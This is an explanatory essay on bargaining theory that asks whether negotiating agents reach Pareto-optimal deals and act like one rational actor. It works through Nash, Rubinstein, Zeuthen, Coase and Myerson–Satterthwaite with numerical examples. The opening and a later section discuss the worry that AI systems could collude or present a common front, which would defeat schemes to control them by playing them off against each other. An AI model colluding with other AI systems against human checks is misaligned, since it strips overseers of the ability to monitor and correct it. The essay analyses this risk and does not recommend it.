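# Do negotiating agents reach Pareto-optimal agreements and act like a single rational actor?

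## What would it mean for a group of negotiators to act like one rational actor?

Agents with different goals can often all gain by making a deal. For example, two firms may each hold a patent that the other needs more, or two states may both be paying for weapons that neither would want if the other had none. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that sufficiently intelligent agents would find every such deal, so a group of them would behave like one agent with one set of goals.

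The best-known statement of the idea is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In point 35 of the version on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky writes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". He was arguing against proposals to keep AI systems in check by playing them off against each other. Such a check would fail if the systems colluded, just as an audit is worthless if the auditor colludes with the accountants.

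The claim is hedged, because "can" concerns ability and "probably" allows for exceptions. It also leaves open what behaving as a single agent would involve, and whether the claim is true depends a good deal on that. Economists have studied bargaining since the nineteenth century, and their terms help distinguish several things the phrase might mean.

### Two agents, a machine and a storeroom

Suppose two agents, A and B, share 10 hours on a machine and 10 units of storage. A values each hour at 3 and each unit of storage at 1, while B values each hour at 1 and each unit of storage at 3.

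These values give each agent a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it. Nash (1950) points out in *The Bargaining Problem* that if u is a utility function for a person, then so is au + b for any positive a. The zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so A's 3 can't be compared with B's 3. The reference page *Utility function* describes utility as an abstract measure of how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to the other things it pursues, rather than something agents pursue in itself.

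An expected-utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out. If A and B tossed a coin for both goods, A would have an even chance of getting 40 or 0, which averages 20. Splitting both goods equally also gives A 20, from 5 hours at 3 and 5 units of storage at 1, so A would be indifferent between the coin toss and the split, as would B.

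Both would do better to specialise. If A takes all the hours and B takes all the storage, each gets a utility of 30 instead of 20. The even split was therefore not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change can make one party better off without making another worse off. The specialised split meets this definition, because A can get more than 30 only by taking storage from B, and each unit A takes adds 1 to A's utility and subtracts 3 from B's.

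The frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes, drawn on a graph with one party's utility on each axis. Here it consists of two straight lines, one from (40, 0), where A has everything, to a corner at (30, 30), and one from there to (0, 40). The parties can reach any point on these lines on average, even if the goods can't be finely divided, because Nash lets them gamble. A coin toss between (40, 0) and (30, 30) gives them an average of (35, 15), the same as if A took all the hours and half the storage.

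The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo. It depends on the parties' circumstances as well as their tastes. If each agent already owns half of everything, the disagreement point is (20, 20). If neither may touch the machine or the storeroom until both have signed, it is (0, 0). No agent has a reason to accept less than it could have by walking away, so from (20, 20), the deals on the frontier that both would accept run only from about (33, 20) to about (20, 33).

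When the agents' gains can be added, for example because both measure utility in dollars, the surplus is the total gain over the disagreement point that a deal makes possible. If the disagreement point is (20, 20), the surplus is 20 dollars.

### What an observer can learn from one good deal

Suppose A and B had a single objective. The usual candidate is a weighted sum of their utilities. The group multiplies A's utility by one weight and B's by another, adds the results, and chooses the outcome with the largest total. The weights set the rate at which the group is willing to trade one member's utility for the other's.

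If B's weight is 1 and A's weight is w, the outcome (30, 30) scores 30w + 30. Giving A everything scores 40w, which is higher only if w is above 3, and giving B everything scores 40, which is higher only if w is below 1/3. So when w is between 1/3 and 3, the two agents can do no better than (30, 30). The same calculation for other deals gives the following.

| Deal | A's utility | B's utility | Ratios of A's weight to B's at which no deal scores higher |
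|---|---|---|---|
| B takes everything | 0 | 40 | 1/3 or less |
| A takes half the hours, B the rest | 15 | 35 | exactly 1/3 |
| A takes the hours, B the storage | 30 | 30 | anything from 1/3 to 3 |
| A takes the hours and half the storage | 35 | 15 | exactly 3 |
| A takes everything | 40 | 0 | 3 or more |
| Even split of both goods | 20 | 20 | none |

Each deal on the frontier is the best one for some pair of weights. This holds generally under standard assumptions, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains the geometry: the weights match the slope of the frontier at the chosen point. A corner has no single slope, so a wide range of weights leads to (30, 30). An observer who sees A and B settle there can tell that the deal is Pareto-optimal, but not whether they count A's utility for a third as much as B's or three times as much.

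More goods would narrow the range of weights. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small possessions. In the deal that Nash's theory selects, Bill trades a book, whip, ball and bat for a pen, toy and knife, which raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. A calculation from Nash's table of values shows that this deal maximises a weighted sum of their utilities only if Jack's weight is between two and three times Bill's. Nash calls the units of utility arbitrary, so the larger weight doesn't show that Jack is the stronger party. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by 2.5 changes nothing about what Jack wants, but the range becomes 0.8 to 1.2. Economists often interpret weights as bargaining power, as does *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), but that interpretation is safe only once everyone has agreed on the units.

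### Three claims in one phrase

With these terms in hand, "behave as a single agent" comes apart into three claims:

1. In each deal they make, the agents reach the frontier.
2. Their deals over time all fit one fixed objective.
3. An outsider cannot tell them from one agent.

Economists would call a group a single rational actor if its choices, taken together, are those of one expected-utility maximiser with fixed preferences. The machine and storeroom examples show why clever agents need not form such an actor even if they stop wasting opportunities, although people who argue that agents will stop wasting opportunities often conclude that they will.

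Suppose A and B negotiate a new deal each day. On Monday only A has a good offer from someone else, so A can demand more, and they settle on (35, 15). On Tuesday only B has such an offer, and they settle on (15, 35). Both deals are on the frontier, but no single pair of weights fits both, because the ratio of A's weight to B's must be 3 on Monday and 1/3 on Tuesday. Each agent gets 50 over the two days, but would have gotten 60 if they had settled on (30, 30) both times.

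An objective other than a weighted sum could not account for both days either, if the group maximises expected utility and follows its members' preferences whenever they are unanimous. A coin toss between Monday's deal and Tuesday's is worth 25 to each agent, so both prefer (30, 30), and the group must too. The group values the toss at the average of its values for the two deals, so it must rank at least one of them below (30, 30). But it chose that deal on a day when (30, 30) was available.

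One could reasonably reply that agents able to reach a deal that wastes nothing on Monday would surely notice that they were about to lose 10 each by Tuesday night, and would bargain over both days as one package. If that package was on the frontier for the two days together, one pair of weights would fit it. But to reach that frontier, the agents have to foresee the later deals and make promises about them, and A, who is in the stronger position on Monday, has to accept less that day in return for B's promise about Tuesday. That is much harder than dividing a machine and a storeroom well once.

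Even negotiators who agree on a package that covers the whole future may not act like one rational actor. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies one agent that acts on behalf of several parties. If the parties start with the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If their beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal plan changes the weights over time, according to how well each party's beliefs predict what the agent observes.

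A market can also reach Pareto-optimal outcomes without acting like a single rational actor. Its equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, but *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes that the participants' tastes and initial holdings usually determine which Pareto-optimal point it reaches. There is no reason in advance to expect that point to maximise any particular group objective. Suppose A starts with 8 hours and 8 units of storage, and B with 2 of each. Supply meets demand at a price of three units of storage per hour, so A buys B's 2 hours for 6 units of storage, and they finish at (32, 24). If they swap starting holdings, they finish at (24, 32). Both results are on the frontier and nobody's tastes have changed, but the ratio of weights that fits has gone from 3 to 1/3. A market where wealth keeps shifting between participants could therefore stay efficient without having a lasting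 objective.

Some economic definitions of coordination allow the weight given to each member's utility to change over time. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, a group counts as coordinating if, in each period, its members' consumption maximises a weighted sum of their utilities within what they can afford. Because each period has its own weights, a group could meet this definition for years without using the same weights twice.

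### The view from outside

Whether an outsider could tell the group from a single agent depends on what the outsider sees and knows. Some set of weights will always fit a single deal on the frontier, so seeing one deal gives no reason to think that more than one agent is at work. An outsider who sees the deals from both Monday and Tuesday, and knows what A and B want, does have a reason to think so.

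An outsider can also test whether a pair acts like one agent by trying to divide them. Suppose a stranger privately offers A a gift that would raise A's utility by 2 if A does something that lowers B's utility by 10. A single agent that weighted the two utilities equally would refuse, but A would accept unless something held it to its understanding with B. So a pair whose past deals all fit one objective might still stop acting like one agent the first time somebody made such an offer.

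A group can also present a common front to outsiders without having a consistent objective. A and B might argue every morning over the hours, with weights that change from day to day, and still never let a third party use the machine. The blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes something similar. It interprets Yudkowsky's worry as being that separate AIs will cooperate enough to "function as a unitary AGI", and suggests that relations among the AIs might satisfy every ideal of voluntary cooperation with checks and balances while humans faced what amounted to an unchecked government. A common front is a problem for anyone who hopes to play AI systems off against each other, whether or not there is a fixed objective behind it. How soon AI systems could form one is disputed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts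 that their reasoning about each other's code will matter much for early cooperation.

The claim that a group acts like a single agent with a fixed objective has content only if we specify beforehand what the objective depends on, in this case the members' own utilities from what they receive. The claim must also rule out some behaviour that the group might have shown. Otherwise it is true of any group, even a crowd leaving a stadium, because whatever the group does perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other.

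We therefore need to test both whether agents reach the frontier and whether they have a fixed objective, and the two tests need different evidence. Nash's theory cannot settle whether agents reach the frontier, because Nash assumed that they do. The bargainers in his model are highly rational, are equally skilled, know each other's tastes fully, and never settle on an outcome that both could improve. A single deal can be enough to show that real agents fell short of the frontier. For example, anyone who knows what A and B want, and sees them split everything evenly, knows that they have missed a better deal. Testing for a fixed objective takes a series of deals, because no single deal on the frontier can refute it. The deals should preferably be made while the parties' fortunes and beliefs are changing, and the test is whether any one set of weights fits them all.

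## When does bargaining theory predict a deal on the frontier?

Economists predict the outcome of a negotiation in two ways. In the axiomatic approach, they list conditions that a sensible outcome should meet and look for one that meets them all. In the strategic approach, they specify who can make offers and when, and work out what self-interested parties would do. The best-known axiomatic theories assume Pareto optimality as one of their conditions, so explaining why the parties would reach the frontier requires a strategic model.

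### Nash's solution and its rivals

Nash looked for a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one outcome from the feasible outcomes and the disagreement point. Economists now usually present his theory as four axioms, as Vartiainen (2012) does in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*:

- Pareto optimality: the rule picks an outcome on the frontier.
- Scale invariance: measuring a party's utility in different units doesn't change the deal.
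- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks a certain deal, and some of the other deals then become unavailable, it still picks that deal.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the outcome with the largest product (uA − dA)(uB − dB), where uA and uB are the parties' utilities from the deal and dA and dB are their utilities at the disagreement point.

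Suppose that the agents who share a machine and a storeroom would get 30 for A and nothing for B without a deal. On the frontier above 30 for A, B loses three units for each extra unit A gets, so B gets 120 − 3uA. The product of their gains is therefore (uA − 30)(120 − 3uA), which is largest when uA is 35. The deal is (35, 15), with gains of 5 and 15 and a product of 75. If A got 34 or 36 instead, the product would be 72. A and B made the (35, 15) deal on the Monday when only A had a good offer from someone else.

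Nash's proof relies on Pareto optimality to single out one outcome. We can choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible outcome with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because the parties could gamble between that outcome and (1, 1) to get a product above 1. The feasible outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line where the utilities add up to 2. In this larger set, symmetry requires equal utilities, which would still allow outcomes such as (0.5, 0.5). Pareto optimality rules out all of these except (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) remains the solution when we remove the outcomes that were not feasible in the original problem.

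Nash justified the assumption that bargainers reach a Pareto-optimal deal by saying that each individual wants as much as possible from the bargain. But two people who both want a better deal can still fail to reach one.

Roth later showed that the other axioms come close to implying Pareto optimality. Suppose a rule picked a deal that left room for both parties to gain 10 percent more. If every possible gain is divided by 1.1, that deal is still available, so by independence the rule should still pick it. But dividing all the gains by 1.1 is only a change of units, so by scale invariance the rule should divide the chosen gains by 1.1 too. Both can be true only if the chosen gains were zero. So if a rule satisfies these axioms and never leaves anyone worse off than at the disagreement point, it either always reaches the frontier or never produces any gains. Real negotiators need not follow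 such a rule, however. A pair who always ended up with half the gains that Nash's solution gives them would violate independence, and nothing in the theory prevents that.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from different axioms. In Vartiainen's version, they replace independence with the condition that neither party should lose if more deals become available but the most that each could hope for stays the same. The resulting rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Vartiainen also describes an egalitarian rule that gives both parties equal gains, although its result depends on the units of utility.

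| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai and Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | (30, 30) | (30, 30) | (30, 30) |
| (20, 0) | (30, 30) | (32.9, 21.4) | (35, 15) |
| (30, 0) | (35, 15) | (35, 15) | (37.5, 7.5) |

When the disagreement point is (20, 0), A could gain at most 20 and B at most 33.3. Nash's solution gives A half of its maximum gain and B 90 percent of its own, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 64 percent. The rules divide the gains differently, but every deal in the table is on the frontier because each rule has Pareto optimality as an axiom.

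### Alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model that derives efficiency rather than assuming it. Two players divide a dollar. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a proposal in the next round, and they alternate until someone accepts. A dollar in the next round is worth only δ dollars now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both players know everything about the game.

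Rubinstein looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither player could gain by changing their own plan at any stage, including stages they never reach. This requirement rules out empty threats. Without it, as Ray (2006) notes in *Binding Agreements I*, any split can be an equilibrium, because each player can plan to refuse anything less forever. But if δ is 0.9, a player who expects 60 cents in the next round does better to accept 55 cents now than to carry out such a threat.

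Ray derives the outcome as follows. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets at most M, which is worth δM now. The proposer can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1 − δM by offering slightly more than δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. A responder who refuses also gets at least m in the next round, which is worth δm now, so M is at most 1 − δm. Combining the two inequalities shows that m is at least 1/(1 + δ) and M is at most 1/(1 + δ). Since m can't be larger than M, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

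When δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.526 of the dollar and the responder about 0.474. The responder accepts because getting 0.526 a round later is worth only 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 now. If the proposer offered less, the responder would refuse, and the proposer would get 0.474 in the next round. That is worth 0.426 now, 10 cents less than the proposer gets by agreeing immediately. The players agree immediately because waiting shrinks the dollar, and the proposer keeps the amount that a delay would have destroyed.

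As δ approaches 1, both shares approach one half, which is also Nash's solution. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome approaches Nash's solution in two models as the pressure to agree becomes negligible. In one model, players hurry because they are impatient, and in the other, because talks might break down. Vartiainen's proof for impatient players starts from the fact that each player's proposal gives the other δ times the utility the other would get by proposing. Moving from one proposal to the other therefore multiplies one player's utility by δ and divides the other's by δ, so the product of their utilities stays the same. As δ approaches 1, the two proposals close in on the point between them where the product is largest.

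The more patient player gets more. When offers follow each other very quickly and player 2 discounts the future at twice player 1's rate, player 1 gets two thirds of the dollar.

The model also shows how an outside offer affects the split. Suppose player 2 could leave and take 40 cents elsewhere. If this is the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives player 2 the 40 cents plus half of the remaining 60, or 70 cents. But *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a version of the model in which very patient players still split the dollar equally, because nobody believes that player 2 would leave for 40 cents when staying brings 50. The outside offer changes the split only if it is worth more than 50 cents, and then player 2 gets exactly what it is worth. The deal is efficient in both cases, but its position on the frontier depends on whether a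 party gets its alternative while talks continue or only by ending them.

Small changes to the model can make its outcome inefficient, even when the players are fully informed. Suppose each player pays a fixed cost for every round of delay, instead of valuing later money less. If the costs differ, the player with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the money. If the costs are equal, many splits are possible in equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues report that when these equal costs are also small, some equilibria involve refused offers and late agreement. The delays need not become negligible even when the players can exchange offers almost instantly. Binmore and colleagues therefore call it "questionable" that fully informed rational players must reach a Pareto-optimal outcome when bargaining costs are negligible.

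### Haggling by rule

Rubinstein's players work everything out beforehand, so they never haggle. The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin describe a more familiar process in *Rules of Encounter* (1994), a book about negotiation between software agents. In their monotonic concession protocol, the two agents propose deals at the same time. If either proposal gives the other agent at least as much as its own proposal would, they have a deal. Otherwise they start another round, in which each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes by proposing something better for the other. If both repeat their proposals, the talks end at the disagreement point.

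To decide which agent should concede, Rosenschein and Zlotkin use a rule that the economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930. Each agent calculates what fraction of the utility from its own proposal it would lose by accepting the other's, measuring utility from the disagreement point. For example, an agent that asks for 36 and is offered 18 would lose half by giving in. If holding out would lead either to its own proposal or to breakdown, it should hold out as long as the chance of breakdown is less than a half. The fraction is therefore the highest risk of breakdown the agent would accept. The agent with the lower fraction concedes just enough to give the other agent the lower fraction in the next round.

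Suppose A and B follow this rule with a disagreement point of (0, 0), trade in whole units, and propose only deals on the frontier. A first asks for all the hours and 6 units of storage, and B first asks for all the storage and 4 hours.

| Round | A proposes | B proposes | Risk A would run | Risk B would run | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (36, 12) | (18, 34) | 0.50 | 0.65 | A |
| 2 | (33, 21) | (18, 34) | 0.45 | 0.38 | B |
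| 3 | (33, 21) | (24, 32) | 0.27 | 0.34 | A |
| 4 | (31, 27) | (24, 32) | 0.23 | 0.16 | B |
| 5 | (31, 27) | (30, 30) | 0.03 | 0.10 | A |
| 6 | (30, 30) | (30, 30) | 0 | 0 | agreement |

They finish at Nash's solution. Harsanyi (1956) discussed Zeuthen's theory alongside Nash's in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. The two theories are connected because A's fraction is lower than B's exactly when the product of the two agents' utilities is lower under A's proposal than under B's. So the agent whose proposal has the lower product always concedes, and its new proposal has a higher product than the other agent's. In the example, the higher of the two products rises from 612 to 693, 768, 837 and finally 900, the maximum.

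Rosenschein and Zlotkin don't explain how agents find the frontier, because their agents choose proposals from it in the first place, which requires knowing each other's utilities. Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012), in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, point out that each agent also has to search the entire space of possible agreements, which grows exponentially with the number of issues. Agents may also be tempted to break Zeuthen's rule near the end. If the fractions are equal when one more concession would bring agreement, an agent that expects the other to concede does better to stand firm, but both lose everything if neither concedes.

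### Many agents, many goods

In most economies, people make one deal after another, and an early deal might block a better one later. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet et al., 2011) studies when this can happen. Its agents start with some indivisible goods, can pay each other, and accept a deal only if it leaves them strictly better off after payments. Any sequence of such deals ends in an allocation that maximizes the agents' total utility. Tuomas Sandholm first proved this in 1998 for agents who reallocate tasks.

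The proof is short. Payments cancel out, so a deal can benefit everyone involved only if it raises total utility. If a deal does raise the total, the winners can compensate the losers and still gain. The goods can be allocated in only finitely many ways, so the total can't keep rising forever. Trade can't stop before the total reaches its maximum, because moving directly to an allocation with a higher total is itself a deal that everyone involved would accept.

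Without money, the agents can still reach a Pareto-optimal allocation if they agree to any deal that helps someone and hurts nobody. But they may not reach the highest total value. If a good is worth 4 to its owner and 7 to someone who has nothing to offer in return, the owner keeps it.

These results assume that a deal can include any number of goods and agents. Endriss and colleagues give an example in which trading one good at a time prevents a better deal. Agent 1 owns two goods, which it values at 2 and 3 separately but at 7 together. Agent 2 values each good at 3 and the pair at 8. Agent 1 would lose 4 or 5 by selling one good, which is worth only 3 to agent 2. They therefore make no trade and the total value stays at 7, although both would be better off if agent 2 bought the pair for 7.5.

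Pairwise swaps can fail to reach the best allocation even when the value of each good doesn't depend on what else an agent holds. Suppose agent 1 has a drill and wants a saw, agent 2 has a saw and wants a ladder, and agent 3 has a ladder and wants a drill. Each agent values its own tool at 1, the tool it wants at 2, and the remaining tool at 0. In any swap between two of them, one gains 1 and the other loses 1, so no payment could leave both better off. If all three trade at once, each gets the tool it wants and the total value rises from 3 to 6.

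A central organiser could find this trade with the top trading cycle procedure, in which each agent points to the owner of the tool it wants most and the agents trade around any loop that appears. Damamme, Beynier and colleagues call it the undisputed method of choice when each agent gets exactly one item, but a centralised procedure may not suit independent agents. Money could also help if the agents can sell tools one at a time. Agent 1 could buy the saw for 1.5, then agent 2 the ladder for 1.5, and agent 3 the drill for 1.5. Endriss and colleagues prove that single sales are always enough when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items.

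In general, no simple kind of deal is enough to guarantee that agents reach the best allocation. Endriss and colleagues show that for any deal that doesn't break down into separate deals between different people, there are preferences and starting holdings for which agents can't reach the best allocation without that deal. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet note in *Trajectories of Goods in Distributed Allocation* that limits on who may trade with whom also usually make it impossible to guarantee that trade will lead to an optimal allocation.

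Even when agents can reach an allocation through small deals, they may need far too many of them. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (Dunne, 2011) studies two agents who move one good at a time and make only deals that raise total utility. For any number of goods m ≥ 7, it constructs preferences for which some reallocations need at least (77/256) × 2^m − 2 deals. With 20 goods, that is more than 315,000 deals for a reallocation that one large deal could achieve. Deciding whether any sequence of deals meets these restrictions and reaches a given allocation is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

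Dunne concedes that the preferences in this construction are highly artificial, but the number of deals can still grow exponentially even when an extra good never makes a bundle less valuable. The number of agents allowed in each deal can also matter greatly. Some reallocations that k agents could complete in one deal would take exponentially many deals if only k − 1 could take part in each, and would be impossible with k − 2. These obstacles are largely problems of search and organisation, so more intelligent agents should overcome them more often.

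### The Coase theorem

Ronald Coase applied a similar idea to harms in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). According to what economists now call the Coase theorem, if rights are clearly defined and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach an efficient arrangement no matter who holds the rights at the start.

Suppose a rancher's cattle do 100 dollars of damage a year to a neighbouring farmer's crops, and a fence would cost 60 dollars a year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, the rancher pays for the fence, and if not, the farmer does, because either would rather pay 60 dollars than lose 100. If the fence cost 140 dollars, nobody would build it either way. Liability therefore affects who pays, but not whether the fence is built.

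The theorem requires each side to know who has which rights and to be able to enforce those rights and any contract about them. The parties must also be able to find each other, learn what a deal is worth, negotiate it and monitor it at no cost. The arrangement will be the same whoever starts with the rights only if the parties also have money to pay with and becoming richer or poorer doesn't change how much they value what is at stake. Without these last two conditions, changing who starts with the rights may move the parties to a different point on the frontier, as happened when A and B swapped starting holdings in their barter market.

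Coase stressed that bargaining is usually costly. Critics add that the theorem is close to a tautology, because one can count anything that prevents a good deal as a cost of bargaining. The theorem is most useful as a guide to where to look for the cause when a deal fails.

### Three or more parties

Larger groups find it easier to reach the frontier when they choose one option for everybody. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?*, prove that if nobody is indifferent between any two options, a choice that is Pareto-optimal for some members is also Pareto-optimal for the whole group, because any change would hurt someone in the smaller group. They also quote a formula for the expected number of Pareto-optimal options when everyone's rankings are random. With ten options, it gives about three for two people and about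 eight for five. The Pareto-optimal share rose more slowly with group size in most of their data on real preferences, which included rankings of sushi and films. Pareto optimality may still be a weak test of how well a large committee negotiated, because one member's favourite would also qualify.

Dividing something is harder, because each member wants a larger share. Suppose three players must agree unanimously on how to divide a dollar, and whoever first refuses a proposal makes the next one. A dollar in the next round is worth δ now. Ray presents an argument by Herrero and Shaked that if δ is more than a half, many outcomes are possible in equilibrium, including inefficient ones. Suppose the players all expect a certain plan, and the proposer departs from it. At least one of the two responders is then offered half a dollar or less. That responder refuses, because everyone expects a player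 who refuses such an offer to get the whole dollar in the next round, which is worth more than the offer. The others go along with this because blocking it would bring the same punishment on them. So anyone who tries to replace a wasteful plan with a better one gets nothing.

Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that players' strategies ignore the history of the talks. The only equilibrium is then one in which the players agree immediately. When δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.357 and the others about 0.321 each. Binmore and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify even for two players. It implies that if someone is supposed to offer an equal split but has always demanded 60 percent, the other player still expects an equal split next time. Vartiainen describes a result by Krishna and Serrano, who change the rules instead. They let players who accept their shares leave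 with them, which gives a single outcome without any assumption about history.

Further problems appear when some players can make a deal without the others. Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta studied this in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (1993). In their model, a proposer names a coalition and a way to divide what it can earn. If all its members accept, they leave with their earnings and the remaining players keep bargaining. Otherwise, the first to refuse makes the next proposal. Both delay and inefficient coalitions can occur, even though everyone is fully informed and no strategy depends on history.

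Chatterjee and his colleagues showed that very patient players agree efficiently, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition can earn more per head than the whole group. Suppose three players can earn 100 together, any two can earn 80, and one alone earns nothing. A pair then earns 40 per head, and the whole group only about 33. Very patient players would expect about 40 each from forming a pair, so a proposer who wanted to include everyone would have to give the other two about 40 each and would keep only about 20. The proposer therefore forms a pair, and the three together earn 80 instead of 100.

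Delay can occur when a player would rather wait for competitors to leave. Suppose any two of players 2, 3 and 4 can earn 100 together, player 1 can earn 50 with any one of them, and no other coalition earns anything. When δ is 0.9, player 2 would demand about 47 to join player 1, because it could form a more valuable pair with player 3 or 4. That would leave player 1 with less than 3. Player 1 does better to make an offer that everyone knows player 2 will refuse, let two of the others pair up and leave, and then split 50 with the one who remains. Player 1's share is then worth about 20, even after two rounds of delay.

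### What the predictions of efficiency rest on

Between them, the models that predict a deal on the frontier rely on the following assumptions. None of the models needs all of them.

- The parties know each other's preferences and how costly delay is to each of them.
- They will carry out whatever they agree to, or someone will make them.
- Nobody can gain by binding themselves to an extreme demand before the talks begin.
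- Delay is costly, and in a way that leaves only one credible outcome.
- It is clear who owns what, and negotiating costs nothing.
- The parties can find and propose any deal, however many goods and people it involves.
- They have enough money for side payments, if the aim is the largest total and not just some point on the frontier.
- In groups of three or more, earlier refusals don't change what the players expect, and no smaller coalition can earn more per head than the whole group.

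## What keeps rational agents off the frontier?

The players in Rubinstein's bargaining model agree immediately because each knows exactly what the other will accept. Real negotiators seldom know that, and they may also doubt that the other side will keep its promises. Either problem can make rational agents miss a deal that both would welcome. A race to commit to tough demands or an honest disagreement about what is fair can have the same effect.

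### Hidden values

Private information is something that one party knows and the other does not. Suppose a seller owns an object that a buyer might want. Only the seller knows their cost, meaning the lowest price they would accept, and only the buyer knows their value, meaning the highest price they would pay. They should trade whenever the value is higher than the cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no method of bargaining leads to trade in exactly those cases if the following conditions hold:

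- The cost and the value are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to the other.
- The cost could lie anywhere in some range, the value could lie anywhere in another, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both parties care only about their average gain in money.
- Each party, knowing their own cost or value, can refuse to take part if they expect to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal contributes money.

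Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every sequence of offers, deadlines and mediators. To prove it, they imagine a mediator who asks each party what the item is worth to them, works out how someone with that valuation would have played the original game, and carries out the result. Anyone who could gain by lying to this mediator could also have gained by playing the original game differently, so the original strategies weren't in equilibrium. The proof therefore only has to consider mediators that no one can gain by lying to.

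Efficient trade doesn't create enough gain to keep both sides honest. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the mediator arranges a trade whenever the value is higher. A buyer with a value of 0.60 then gets the object 60 percent of the time. A buyer with a value of 0.61 could report 0.60, pay the same price, and be 0.01 better off than the 0.60 buyer each time they got the object. To keep the 0.61 buyer honest, the mediator must let them gain about 0.006 more on average than the 0.60 buyer. These steps add up from zero, so a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain 1/6 on average. The two sides together need 1/3, but efficient trade creates an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

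Without an outsider's money, the best attainable rule in this example is to trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this, in which the buyer and seller each write down a price and trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they don't trade, although a price of 0.5 would have given each of them a gain of 0.1.

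| Rule | Chance of trade | Average total gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever the value is higher (unattainable) | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Trade when the value is higher by at least 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Trade at a fixed price of 1/2 if both agree | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Trade only through a broker who maximises profit | 12.5% | 1/12, including the broker's profit | 50% |

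Even the best attainable rule loses seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but it keeps 84 percent of the gains because the trades it loses are the least valuable.

Letting a buyer and seller keep talking after they see prices of 0.48 and 0.52 would not guarantee an efficient agreement, because the theorem covers games with any number of rounds. If they expected a second round, they would name tougher prices in the first. Making them more rational would not help either, because the theorem already assumes that they make no mistakes.

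Private information also limits the Coase theorem, under which initial ownership doesn't affect who ends up with an object. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, show that when private gains and losses follow a uniform distribution, the most efficient rule favours the status quo. The initial owner is therefore more likely to keep the object than would be efficient.

### Ways around the theorem

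Changing the conditions can make efficient trade possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces a trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can also be possible when how much people value money depends on what else they have.

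The parties can also agree on a rule before either learns what the object is worth to them. In the uniform example, a rule that always leads to efficient trade could give each side an average gain of 1/12. But a buyer who then learned that the object was worthless to them would expect to lose 1/12 and want to back out, so someone must hold the parties to the agreement.

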